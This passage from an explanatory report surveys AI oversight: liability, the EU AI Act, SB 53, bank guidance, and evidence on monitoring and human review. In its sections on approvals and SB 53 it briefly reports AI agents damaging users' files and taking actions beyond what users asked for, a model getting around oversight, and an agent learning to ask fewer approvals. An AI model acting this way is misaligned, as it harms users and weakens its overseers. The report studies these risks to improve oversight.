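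One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. A light on the control panel had gone out, which the operators took to mean that the valve was closed, but it meant only that the system had sent the command to close it. The operators then cut back the emergency water supply, and much of the public account was about their error.

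Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors during a storm, and the flight computers switched to a mode in which the pilots had to fly by hand. Automation had done most of their flying for years, and they had to take over at the hardest moment. Grote and colleagues note that the switch overwhelmed the pilots' ability to understand what was happening.

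An office can create the same situation unintentionally. If an AI system reads 2,000 invoices a day and one employee must approve them all, the employee has 14.4 seconds for each in an eight-hour shift. If a payment goes to a stranger's account, the record will show that the employee approved it, so the employee can be blamed no matter how few errors such a check catches.

The idea doesn't excuse every operator. An employee who had enough time, a clear warning and the authority to stop a payment, but ignored the warning, had control and should be held responsible. Before naming anyone as responsible for a system, a manager can ask whether that person has all three. A company may also try to shift blame to the machine, as Air Canada did with its chatbot. Under a California law, AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability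 by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

### What the EU's AI Act requires after release

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. These include systems that select job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or mark exams, as well as AI in many medical devices. A bank's system for deciding on personal loans is high-risk, but a company's invoice reader normally isn't.

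The Act divides human oversight between developer and deployer much as Grote and colleagues recommend. Under Article 14, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it while it is in use. The developer must enable them to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it.

Article 26 sets out what the deployer must do. Its managers have to:

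- use the system according to the developer's instructions, and make sure that any input data they control are relevant and representative;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, suspend it and inform the developer and the authorities;
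- keep the logs under their control for at least six months;
- tell employees before using the system on them at work.

The requirement that overseers have authority matters most. A hospital that names a nurse as overseer but forbids the nurse to overrule the system has not met it. The rule on logs is also useful, because a company whose alarm takes 45 days to go off can't investigate if it keeps logs for only 30 days.

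Article 72 requires the developer to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use, following a written plan. If the system turns out not to comply with the Act, the developer must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Much of the data has to come from deployers, so the developer may be unable to monitor the system if its contract with them doesn't cover data sharing.

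For most high-risk uses that are not part of a regulated product, the developer assesses its own system before release. National market surveillance authorities (for banks, usually the financial supervisor) can then demand documents and investigate. A company that breaches these duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which analysed a draft of the law, expected that few companies would have the expertise to create the required risk management system by themselves.

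The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and until August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. On that timetable, a European bank has until December 2027 to train its overseers and set up its logs.

Separate rules have applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce risks to society as a whole, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office checks compliance and has had the power to fine developers since August 2026.

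### California's law for the largest developers

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A bank or hospital that only uses such a model has no duties under the act.

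A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must cover who in the company makes sure these processes happen, and how the company deals with the risk that a model it uses internally gets around oversight. Managers must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with reasons, within 30 days. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months, and give employees an anonymous way to report dangers.

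SB 53 largely lets a company decide what goes in its framework but requires the company to follow it. If a developer doesn't follow its own framework, or fails to publish or report what the law requires, the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not require an external audit, only that the framework describe how the company uses outside assessors.

Both SB 53 and the AI Act set deadlines for reporting incidents:

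| Law | Event | Report within |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 15 days |
| EU AI Act | A death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

These deadlines run from when the company becomes aware of the incident, or in California discovers it. A company that monitors its system poorly will therefore find out later and report later, without missing a deadline. The EU's separate duty to monitor partly closes this gap. SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers, for example, a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, but not a fault that gives a million customers wrong answers.

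### Banks and their models

In 2011, long before the current generation of AI, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance asking American banks to keep an inventory of their models, have each model validated by people who had not built it, monitor models in use and review them at least once a year. The central idea was "effective challenge", critical analysis by people informed and objective enough to find a model's weaknesses and influential enough to get them fixed. This is a demanding standard for the second line, because a risk analyst whose objections the lenders can ignore doesn't meet it.

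In April 2026 these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced that guidance. The new version keeps validation, monitoring and independent challenge, but ties the amount of work to each model's importance and risk. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A manager at such a bank would still need to know which models the bank uses, decide how much depends on each, and arrange for independent staff to test the important ones. Internal audit checks that process, and government examiners look at the bank's risk management as a whole. Because the new version is guidance, not law, departing from it is not a violation in itself, though examiners can act against unsafe practices.

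The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because the agencies consider them too new and fast-changing. It therefore covers the bank's statistical loan model but not the chatbot that explains the loan to customers. This is awkward because the chatbot is harder to specify and test. A careful bank would apply the same discipline to both, and its general duty to operate safely gives it a reason to.

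### Voluntary frameworks and certificates

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, organizes risk management under four headings. "Govern" covers policies and roles, "map" covers the setting and its risks, "measure" covers testing and monitoring, and "manage" covers the response to those risks. Under the framework, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk. Managers plan monitoring before release, assign people who can override or shut down a system that performs badly, and decide how to retire it safely.

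Nobody checks whether an organization follows NIST's framework, and NIST issues no certificates. However, a Texas law in force since January 2026 gives a company a legal defence if it finds its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows NIST's framework for generative AI or a comparable one.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, is also voluntary, but an organization can pay an outside body to certify that it complies. Top management must set an AI policy, assign responsibilities and provide resources. The organization must then assess its risks, monitor how well its measures work, carry out internal audits and correct any problems found. Top management must review the results at planned intervals. Certificates usually last three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

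The certificate applies to the way an organization manages AI, not to any particular system. If a hospital's supplier is certified, the hospital knows that the supplier has a procedure for detecting and correcting faults, but not how often the supplier's dosing system is wrong, or even whether the audit covered that system, so it should ask. The certificate also does not show that the supplier complies with the EU's AI Act.

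Some newer schemes also test the systems. Desai describes one from the American accountants' institute AICPA and the startup AIUC, which combines an established examination of a company's controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. If a supplier replaces its model every 14 days, it will go through about six versions between tests.

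## Does monitoring make AI systems more reliable?

No controlled trial seems to have compared the harm from AI systems at organizations that monitor them with the harm at similar organizations that don't. The existing evidence, mostly from hospitals, covers only parts of the monitoring process. It shows that checks find real faults and that some updates help while others do damage.

### Why incident counts mislead

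Suppose two hospitals use the same AI system to recommend drug doses, and the system makes 100 wrong recommendations a year at each. One hospital waits for staff to report problems and records 10 errors. The other looks for errors, finds half of them, and fixes enough of the causes to reduce the yearly total to 60. Because it still finds half, it then records 30 errors a year, three times as many as the first hospital, even though its system makes 40% fewer.

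Incentives can distort the counts further. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, said that rewarding people for being accident-free can discourage them from reporting accidents. David Bates of Harvard said that much of medicine's effort to reduce risk depends on voluntary reports, and that this effort has reduced harm less than he would like.

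Organizations that monitor differ from the rest in other ways. ONC, the US government's health IT office, found in a 2024 survey that larger, urban and chain-owned hospitals were more likely to check their predictive AI for accuracy and bias. These hospitals probably also have more specialists and money, so if their AI failed less often, the checks might not be the reason. Careful hospitals may also adopt new systems later. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, hospitals that evaluated their predictive AI thoroughly were more likely to be planning to use generative AI than already using it.

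To avoid these problems, researchers can have someone outside the monitoring team measure the outcome, for example by counting deaths from hospital records, so that searching harder for AI errors doesn't change the count. An organization with many sites can also introduce monitoring at a few of them at a time, in random order, and compare the sites that have started with those still waiting. This separates the effect of monitoring from other improvements over the same period.

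Researchers can also replay old data through two copies of a prediction model, updating only one. Nothing else differs, so the comparison is precise. But no doctor acted on either copy's predictions, so a replay can't show whether better predictions would have helped anyone.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that is easier to treat when doctors catch it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, the leading American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, where random guessing scores 0.5.

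In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan tested Epic's model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that AUROCs in outside tests have since ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, so the model did as well as Epic had reported at some sites and no better than guessing at others.

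Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. Critics had objected that the first version used antibiotics as an input, although a doctor who orders them usually suspects an infection already. The new version addressed such criticisms and let each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on the same 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 for the new version and 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one.

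The new version still behaved very differently from place to place. This is how it did at each health system when Wong and colleagues set the alert to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Alert score needed | AUROC | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 0.82 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 0.85 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 0.90 | 25% |
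| MetroHealth | 35 | 0.92 | 20% |

If Michigan copied Emory's alert threshold of 37, it would miss many of the patients it catches with a threshold of 14, so a hospital needs its own data to choose the threshold. The 60% detection rate is also too high, because it leaves out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before staff had a blood count. The model can't score these patients reliably, and they made up 30% of Michigan's cases. An alert that caught 60% of the rest would catch only about 42% of all cases.

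In this case an outside check exposed a serious weakness, and a better product followed. Supporters of monitoring would predict that sequence, although nobody knows what Epic would have done without the published criticism. But the correction was slow. All four health systems used the first version for live alerts until they switched to the second. Michigan switched in late 2024, three years after its own researchers published their test. In August 2025 more than 100 organizations were still using the first version. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the better alerts saved lives.

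Smaller checks have found faults too. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes an audit at Stanford of a model for identifying patients who should discuss their wishes for future care. Among 225 hospital patients, clinicians identified 1.5 times as many as the model had predicted, and 2.5 times as many among patients over 90. Hospitals can rarely rely on someone else to have done such work. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 100 commercial AI products for radiology, 64 of which had no peer-reviewed evidence to support them.

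### Replaying the past with and without updates

Finding a fault makes a system more reliable only if the correction works. In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that correction can work. They used 409,307 emergency visits to the children's hospital in Perth, Australia, to simulate a model that forecasts how many beds the hospital will need each day. They trained it on one year of visits, then replayed the next five, retraining it at different intervals. The hospital admitted about 38 children a day from its emergency department.

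| Retraining | Average daily error, in beds |
|---|---|
| Every week | 2.57 |
| Every month | 2.73 |
| Every six months | 3.53 |
| Every year | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 5.86 |
| Never | 7.69 |

The gap grew with time. By 2024 the model that nobody had retrained was off by 10.6 beds a day, compared with 1.79 for the one retrained weekly. Monthly retraining did about as well as weekly retraining while using a quarter of the computing, and one round took about five minutes on four powerful chips.

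This is good evidence for updating but weaker evidence for monitoring, because a hospital could have retrained its model on the first of every month without ever looking at the error rate. Monitoring is justified only if it shows when an update is needed, or which kind.

Two other replays suggest that monitoring can make AI systems more reliable. In *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis and colleagues used six years of data to compare three versions of a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure: the original, a copy retrained every year, and a copy changed only when a test on recent patients showed a need. The test led to one retraining and two simpler adjustments. That copy's predicted risks were closest to the actual rates, while the original overestimated the risk.

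In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted which patients would die in hospital within two weeks. They updated it when a detector found that incoming data no longer resembled the training data, without waiting to learn who had died. On past data from March 2019 to August 2020, which included the first wave of COVID-19, this approach worked better than updating at fixed intervals or leaving the model alone. However, they seem to have chosen the detector's settings by comparing results on the same data, so a hospital that had to choose them in advance would probably gain less.

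The Toronto records also show why a manager can't simply guess which changes matter. The detector found no shift in the data when two of the hospitals upgraded their troponin test for heart damage. But when another hospital changed how often its doctors ordered two other blood tests, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12.

### When updating does nothing, or does harm

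An update can also make a model worse. In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) built a score from American school students' answers to 14 survey questions in 2015. The score estimates the chance that a student reported a suicide attempt in the past year. They then applied it unchanged to four later surveys, the last in 2023. It ranked students about equally well throughout, with an AUROC between 0.852 and 0.860, but overestimated the average risk in three of the four later surveys. In 2017, for instance, it predicted about 121 attempts for every 100 that students reported.

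Ma and colleagues compared two main repairs. Recalibration shifts every student's predicted risk up or down by a single adjustment, without changing their ranking. Refitting re-estimates the weight of every question from new data. With 250 new records, refitting lowered the AUROC by about 0.04, because those records contained only 19 to 27 attempts, too few to estimate so many weights. Recalibration did better in all 50 repetitions for every survey year. With 1,000 records, it still did better in nearly all repetitions.

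In the 2021 survey, the old score was already accurate and updating it mostly added random error, so a fixed policy of updating every two years would have made the score worse that year. Newer models were not reliably better either. When Ma and colleagues built a new score from each survey and applied it to the next, only one of the three stayed well calibrated.

Some large studies of health records have also found little benefit from rebuilding models. Ma and colleagues cite a study by Simon and others of about 13.1 million visits, in which models rebuilt every year had no consistent advantage over the original. Another study they cite followed 115,905 predictions in live use rather than in a replay of past data. The predicted risks were wrong early on, and a simple recalibration corrected them.

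Updating a model on new data can also make it lose what it learned from older data. This happened in Toronto, where training for longer on recent patients made the model fit them too closely. Guan and colleagues warn that such losses may affect rare diseases or small groups of patients. A model could then become dangerous for a few people while its overall score improved, and only checking those groups separately would reveal the problem.

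These results conflict less than they seem to. In Perth, the relation between the inputs and admissions changed greatly, and the hospital's 38 or so admissions a day provided plenty of new data. In the school surveys, the model's ranking stayed accurate and new cases were scarce. An organization can tell which situation it is in by measuring ranking and calibration separately and counting its new cases. If it updates on a fixed schedule without these checks, it is assuming that the model needs updating and that there are enough new cases to do it well.

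### How many hospitals check their AI

ONC's survey gives the best national picture of whether hospitals do any of this. In 2024, 71% of American hospitals that answered used predictive AI connected to their patient records. Most of those users checked at least some of their models, but fewer checked most of them:

| Type of check | At least some models | All or most models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
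| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

About four in ten hospitals using predictive AI either did not monitor most of their models or did not know whether they did. The share that checked all or most of their models for accuracy had risen from 63% in 2023. MedTech Dive reported a similar figure, 61%, from a separate analysis of the 2023 survey.

These figures probably make the hospitals look better than they are. About half of those invited took part, and the answers usually came from the head of IT, who had a reason to describe the department favourably. The survey also did not measure the quality of the monitoring. A hospital that checks a chart once a year could give the same answer as the Mayo Clinic, and hospitals did not have to report whether they had ever corrected anything.

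The survey figures on monitoring describe an older kind of AI than the one that has since spread fastest in hospitals. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use was drafting notes from recorded conversations between doctors and patients. The study did not measure whether hospitals checked these systems.

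Surveys by market researchers and consultancies deserve much less weight. They can show what worries executives, but not whether oversight works. In a Black Book Research survey reported by Advisory Board (2025), 70% of 182 hospital leaders said that at least one of their AI pilots had failed because of weak goals, poor fit with the work or gaps in the data. The survey relied on the leaders' own opinions about why their pilots failed, and nobody measured the failures or compared hospitals with and without oversight. Firms that publish such surveys also often sell advice on the problems the surveys describe.

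### Waymo's fleet

Data on self-driving taxis include both a count of serious harm and a record of exposure, which hospitals rarely have. Waymo reported that over more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have been (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). People outside the company usually learn of an injury crash, so this count depends less than most on how hard the company looks for crashes.

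On November 11, 2026, California barred the same Waymo fleet from freeways after several cars had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt and no cars collided. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept running on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops reported that one had no fix yet.

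None of the freeway incidents would appear in a count of injury crashes. The pauses and recalls can count for or against Waymo's oversight, because its cars had faults but someone found the faults and restricted the service. On the freeways, the state acted before Waymo did.

The 82% figure doesn't measure the effect of monitoring, because Waymo's cars also differ from human drivers in their sensors, their software, the roads they use and the fact that they don't drink or get tired. Measuring that effect directly would require a second fleet of identical cars that nobody watched, which no regulator should allow. A company could instead introduce an improved monitoring procedure city by city, in random order, and compare crash rates per mile. Unless somebody does this, Waymo's record is evidence only that a closely monitored AI system can be much safer than people.

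### Two analogies from outside AI

Experiments on management in other fields show what a good test looks like and how results can change outside the first trial, but they can't establish whether monitoring makes AI systems more reliable.

*Does Management Matter?* (2013), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, reports a randomized experiment in textile plants near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at 20 plants. At 14 of them, they stayed another four months to help managers introduce practices such as recording defects daily, meeting to discuss the causes, and maintaining machines on a schedule. Productivity at those plants rose by 17% in the first year, relative to the other six, and defects fell by about 40%. Because the researchers collected the same data at both groups of plants, better record-keeping could not explain the difference.

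The result is encouraging because the practices closely resemble monitoring and repairing an AI system. But most of these plants had hardly managed quality at all, so they had a lot to gain, and faults are usually easier to find in a loom than in a language model. The benefit also came from the whole package of practices, so it can't be credited to record-keeping alone. About eight years later, the plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, though they were still ahead of the other plants.

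Surgical checklists are a more cautionary case. Before and after an operation, surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists go through a short list of checks, such as confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges. Haynes and colleagues tried this at eight hospitals around the world and reported in 2009 that the death rate had fallen from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11% to 7%. Many health systems then made checklists compulsory.

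In 2014, Urbach and colleagues studied more than 200,000 operations at 101 Ontario hospitals, comparing the three months before each hospital introduced a surgical checklist with the three months after. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, changes small enough to be due to chance. The hospitals reported that they used the checklist almost every time.

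There are at least two explanations. The first trial compared the same hospitals before and after they introduced the checklist, so something else may have improved at the same time. Alternatively, the checklist may work only when a team takes it seriously, which a government can't ensure by requiring a form. A trial in Norway gives some support to the second explanation. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced checklists to surgical departments at two hospitals in random order, and complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. The random order rules out a general improvement over time as the cause. Similarly, a rule requiring every hospital to monitor its AI models could produce near-perfect compliance on paper and no fewer errors.

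### What is established and what is only plausible

Local checks find faults that a supplier's figures do not reveal, as happened with the Epic model at several hospitals. It is also well established that updating can keep some prediction models accurate for years, at least on replayed data, and that a careless update can do harm. An organization that relies on a prediction model therefore has good reason to measure the model's performance on site and test every update before using it.

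Organizations that monitor their AI plausibly cause less harm, but this has not been established. Monitoring reduces harm only if someone acts on what it finds, the repair works, and people make better decisions with the repaired system. At Michigan, acting on the finding took years. There is even less evidence for chatbots and AI agents, because almost all the quantitative studies concern models that predict a single outcome, which researchers can later compare with what happened.

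Part of the reason for the gap is that the necessary trials would be large. Suppose researchers wanted to know whether monitoring cuts a system's error rate from 2% to 1.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance, they would need to check about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.015 × 0.985) / (0.02 − 0.015)² ≈ 10,800

cases in each group. A large hospital chain could manage that. But if the harm in question strikes 1 case in 10,000 and monitoring halves it, the same formula gives about 470,000 cases in each group, and more if errors cluster within hospitals. Only organizations that pool their records could study such harm.

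Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, is looking for American hospitals to help it and the Food and Drug Administration develop a framework for tracking AI medical devices in use. If the hospitals count failures in the same way and join at different times, the project could also provide the missing comparison between hospitals that track their devices this way and those that don't yet. In the meantime, ECRI's chief, Marcus Schabacker, advises hospitals to decide when they buy a device how they will detect a failure and who can take the device offline.

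## Do people who check AI outputs catch the mistakes?

Many organizations try to make an AI system safe by having a person, called a human in the loop, approve its outputs. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Reviewers can prevent harm only if they notice that an output is wrong, know or can find out what is right, and have the time and authority to change it. Experiments have tested each of these conditions and found that reviewers often don't meet them.

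### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does. The paper measured effects with Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of individual results. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23).

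The result depended on who was better at the task. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One team of researchers had used the same design for several tasks, with these results for two of them:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
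| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

A hotel review is either fake or genuine, so overturning a wrong answer always corrects it. The fall in accuracy from 73% to 69% therefore means that for every 100 reviews, people overturned four more correct answers than wrong ones.

As AI improves, review can more easily increase the number of errors. Suppose the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors but wrongly overturns a share *f* of its correct answers. Review reduces the number of errors only if *ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and the reviewer corrects a third of those errors, review increases the total once the reviewer overturns more than 3.7% of the correct answers. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and the reviewer still corrects a third, the limit drops to 0.7%.

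But these figures count all mistakes equally. A pharmacist who needlessly changes a few harmless doses but stops a fatal one is worth having, even if average accuracy falls.

Later evidence has mostly confirmed the pattern. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken by themselves, showed no overall effect, so the loss might have been disappearing. However, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found it again in experiments with generative AI. In 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Where researchers had also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 results, and its margin of error overlaps with that of the earlier estimate, so the loss has not clearly grown. AI agents did the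 searching and data extraction for this analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized trial by Everett and others in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but doctors using AI did not clearly do better than the AI alone.

### Rare errors are easy to miss

People get worse at watching for something the longer they watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces this finding to laboratory studies that Mackworth published in 1948, in which people became less likely to detect brief targets as time passed. Even trained lifeguards become significantly less vigilant within ten minutes of watching continuously, according to *The Sustained Attention Paradox*.

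Mistakes are harder to catch when they are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that people labelling data missed a larger share of their targets when targets were rarer. In one experiment where 10% of the items were targets, they missed 51.1% of them. Adding reviewers didn't help in that case, because a majority vote also misses most targets when each person does. If three such people erred independently, their majority vote would miss 51.6%.

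A reviewer of a good AI system faces the same difficulty, since most of its outputs are correct. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and performed worse than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and others in which doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors that researchers had planted.

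Airports have partly remedied this problem. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* explains that their scanners insert fake images of threats into the X-rays of real luggage, so that screeners see threats more often and detect more of the real ones. A company that uses AI to read invoices could similarly plant 20 false entries a week among those its staff check, and remove any they miss before payment. The company could also use the planted errors to estimate how many mistakes its staff catch. If they caught 35 of the first 100, their true catch rate for similar errors would probably be between 26% and 45%.

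### Wrong answers that look right

Even an attentive reviewer may trust the machine over their own judgment, a tendency called automation bias. Researchers first described it in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and others, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

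| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced got more than half of the cases wrong when the AI's suggestion was misleading. The AI was simulated and was wrong far more often than a hospital would accept, so these figures don't predict how many mistakes radiologists would make in practice.

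Training people to use AI doesn't remove the bias either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. If they did as well as the others on the three cases without deliberate errors, they averaged only about 62% on the three with them. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted the AI at all, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

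Showing reviewers the evidence behind an AI's answer can help or mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI's answers with sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers and to abandon 23 right ones.

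The harmful changes mostly happened when the sources looked convincing. When the AI was wrong and a physician had been right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the convincing sources at random, so the questions that had them may have been harder. Still, a citation that seems to support a wrong answer could plausibly mislead even a careful reviewer who checks the source.

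Giving people a reason to be accurate does not fully protect them from an AI's mistakes. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning problems and a chatbot that secretly gave either right or wrong answers. In their first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong, compared with people who had no chatbot. Rewards for correct answers, together with feedback, improved performance but did not remove this pattern. According to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, participants in one of the experiments followed 92.7% of the chatbot's right advice and 79.8% of its wrong advice.

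However, better design can reduce automation bias. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of which contained planted errors. Some also saw the model's score on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating of the advice's accuracy from three other AI models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the advice. Unlike a general warning about AI's mistakes, the traffic light showed doctors which cases deserved a second look.

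### Too many approvals

Reviewers may also lack time. The policy researcher Ben Green said of Google's process for banning Gmail accounts that "the human overseers are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025)).

AI agents can ask for so many approvals that people stop reading them, a problem researchers call approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, often because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not show what the action would do. For example, a user who approves the command "python3 setup.py" approves whatever that script contains.

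People also approve harmful requests when they have few to review. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, such as sending messages and spending money. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who approved or refused each action individually let through about 40% of those seven.

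Another group first set rules for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They let through about 60% of the excessive actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them, and they approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked. Such rules protect people only if they are willing to choose "never" for some actions.

Users who approve fewer requests individually do not necessarily oversee their agents less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic which suggest that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often. They may be focusing on the actions that matter, or they may interrupt more because they give their agents harder work. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners,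 warns tool designers that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. An agent that learns from a tired user's approvals could therefore learn to ask less often about actions that still need review.

### Green's objection and a reply to it

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people can't do what the policies expect, so the policies don't prevent the algorithms from causing harm. He also argued that the policies make matters worse, because an agency can justify adopting a flawed algorithm by promising that a person will check it. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and its supplier can blame that person, who becomes what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

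Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that any human oversight they propose works. The public would review the justification through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead.

Gaube and colleagues agree that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, but argue that oversight can work if an organization designs the whole job and not just the approval step. They name three conditions for noticing a problem and two for acting on it. For a pharmacist who checks an AI system's recommended doses, the conditions might look like this:

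- **The information is available.** The patient's kidney results reach the pharmacist before the dose reaches the patient.
- **The pharmacist can detect it.** An abnormal result stands out on the screen.
- **The pharmacist can interpret it.** Training and clear standards help them recognize when a dose is dangerous.
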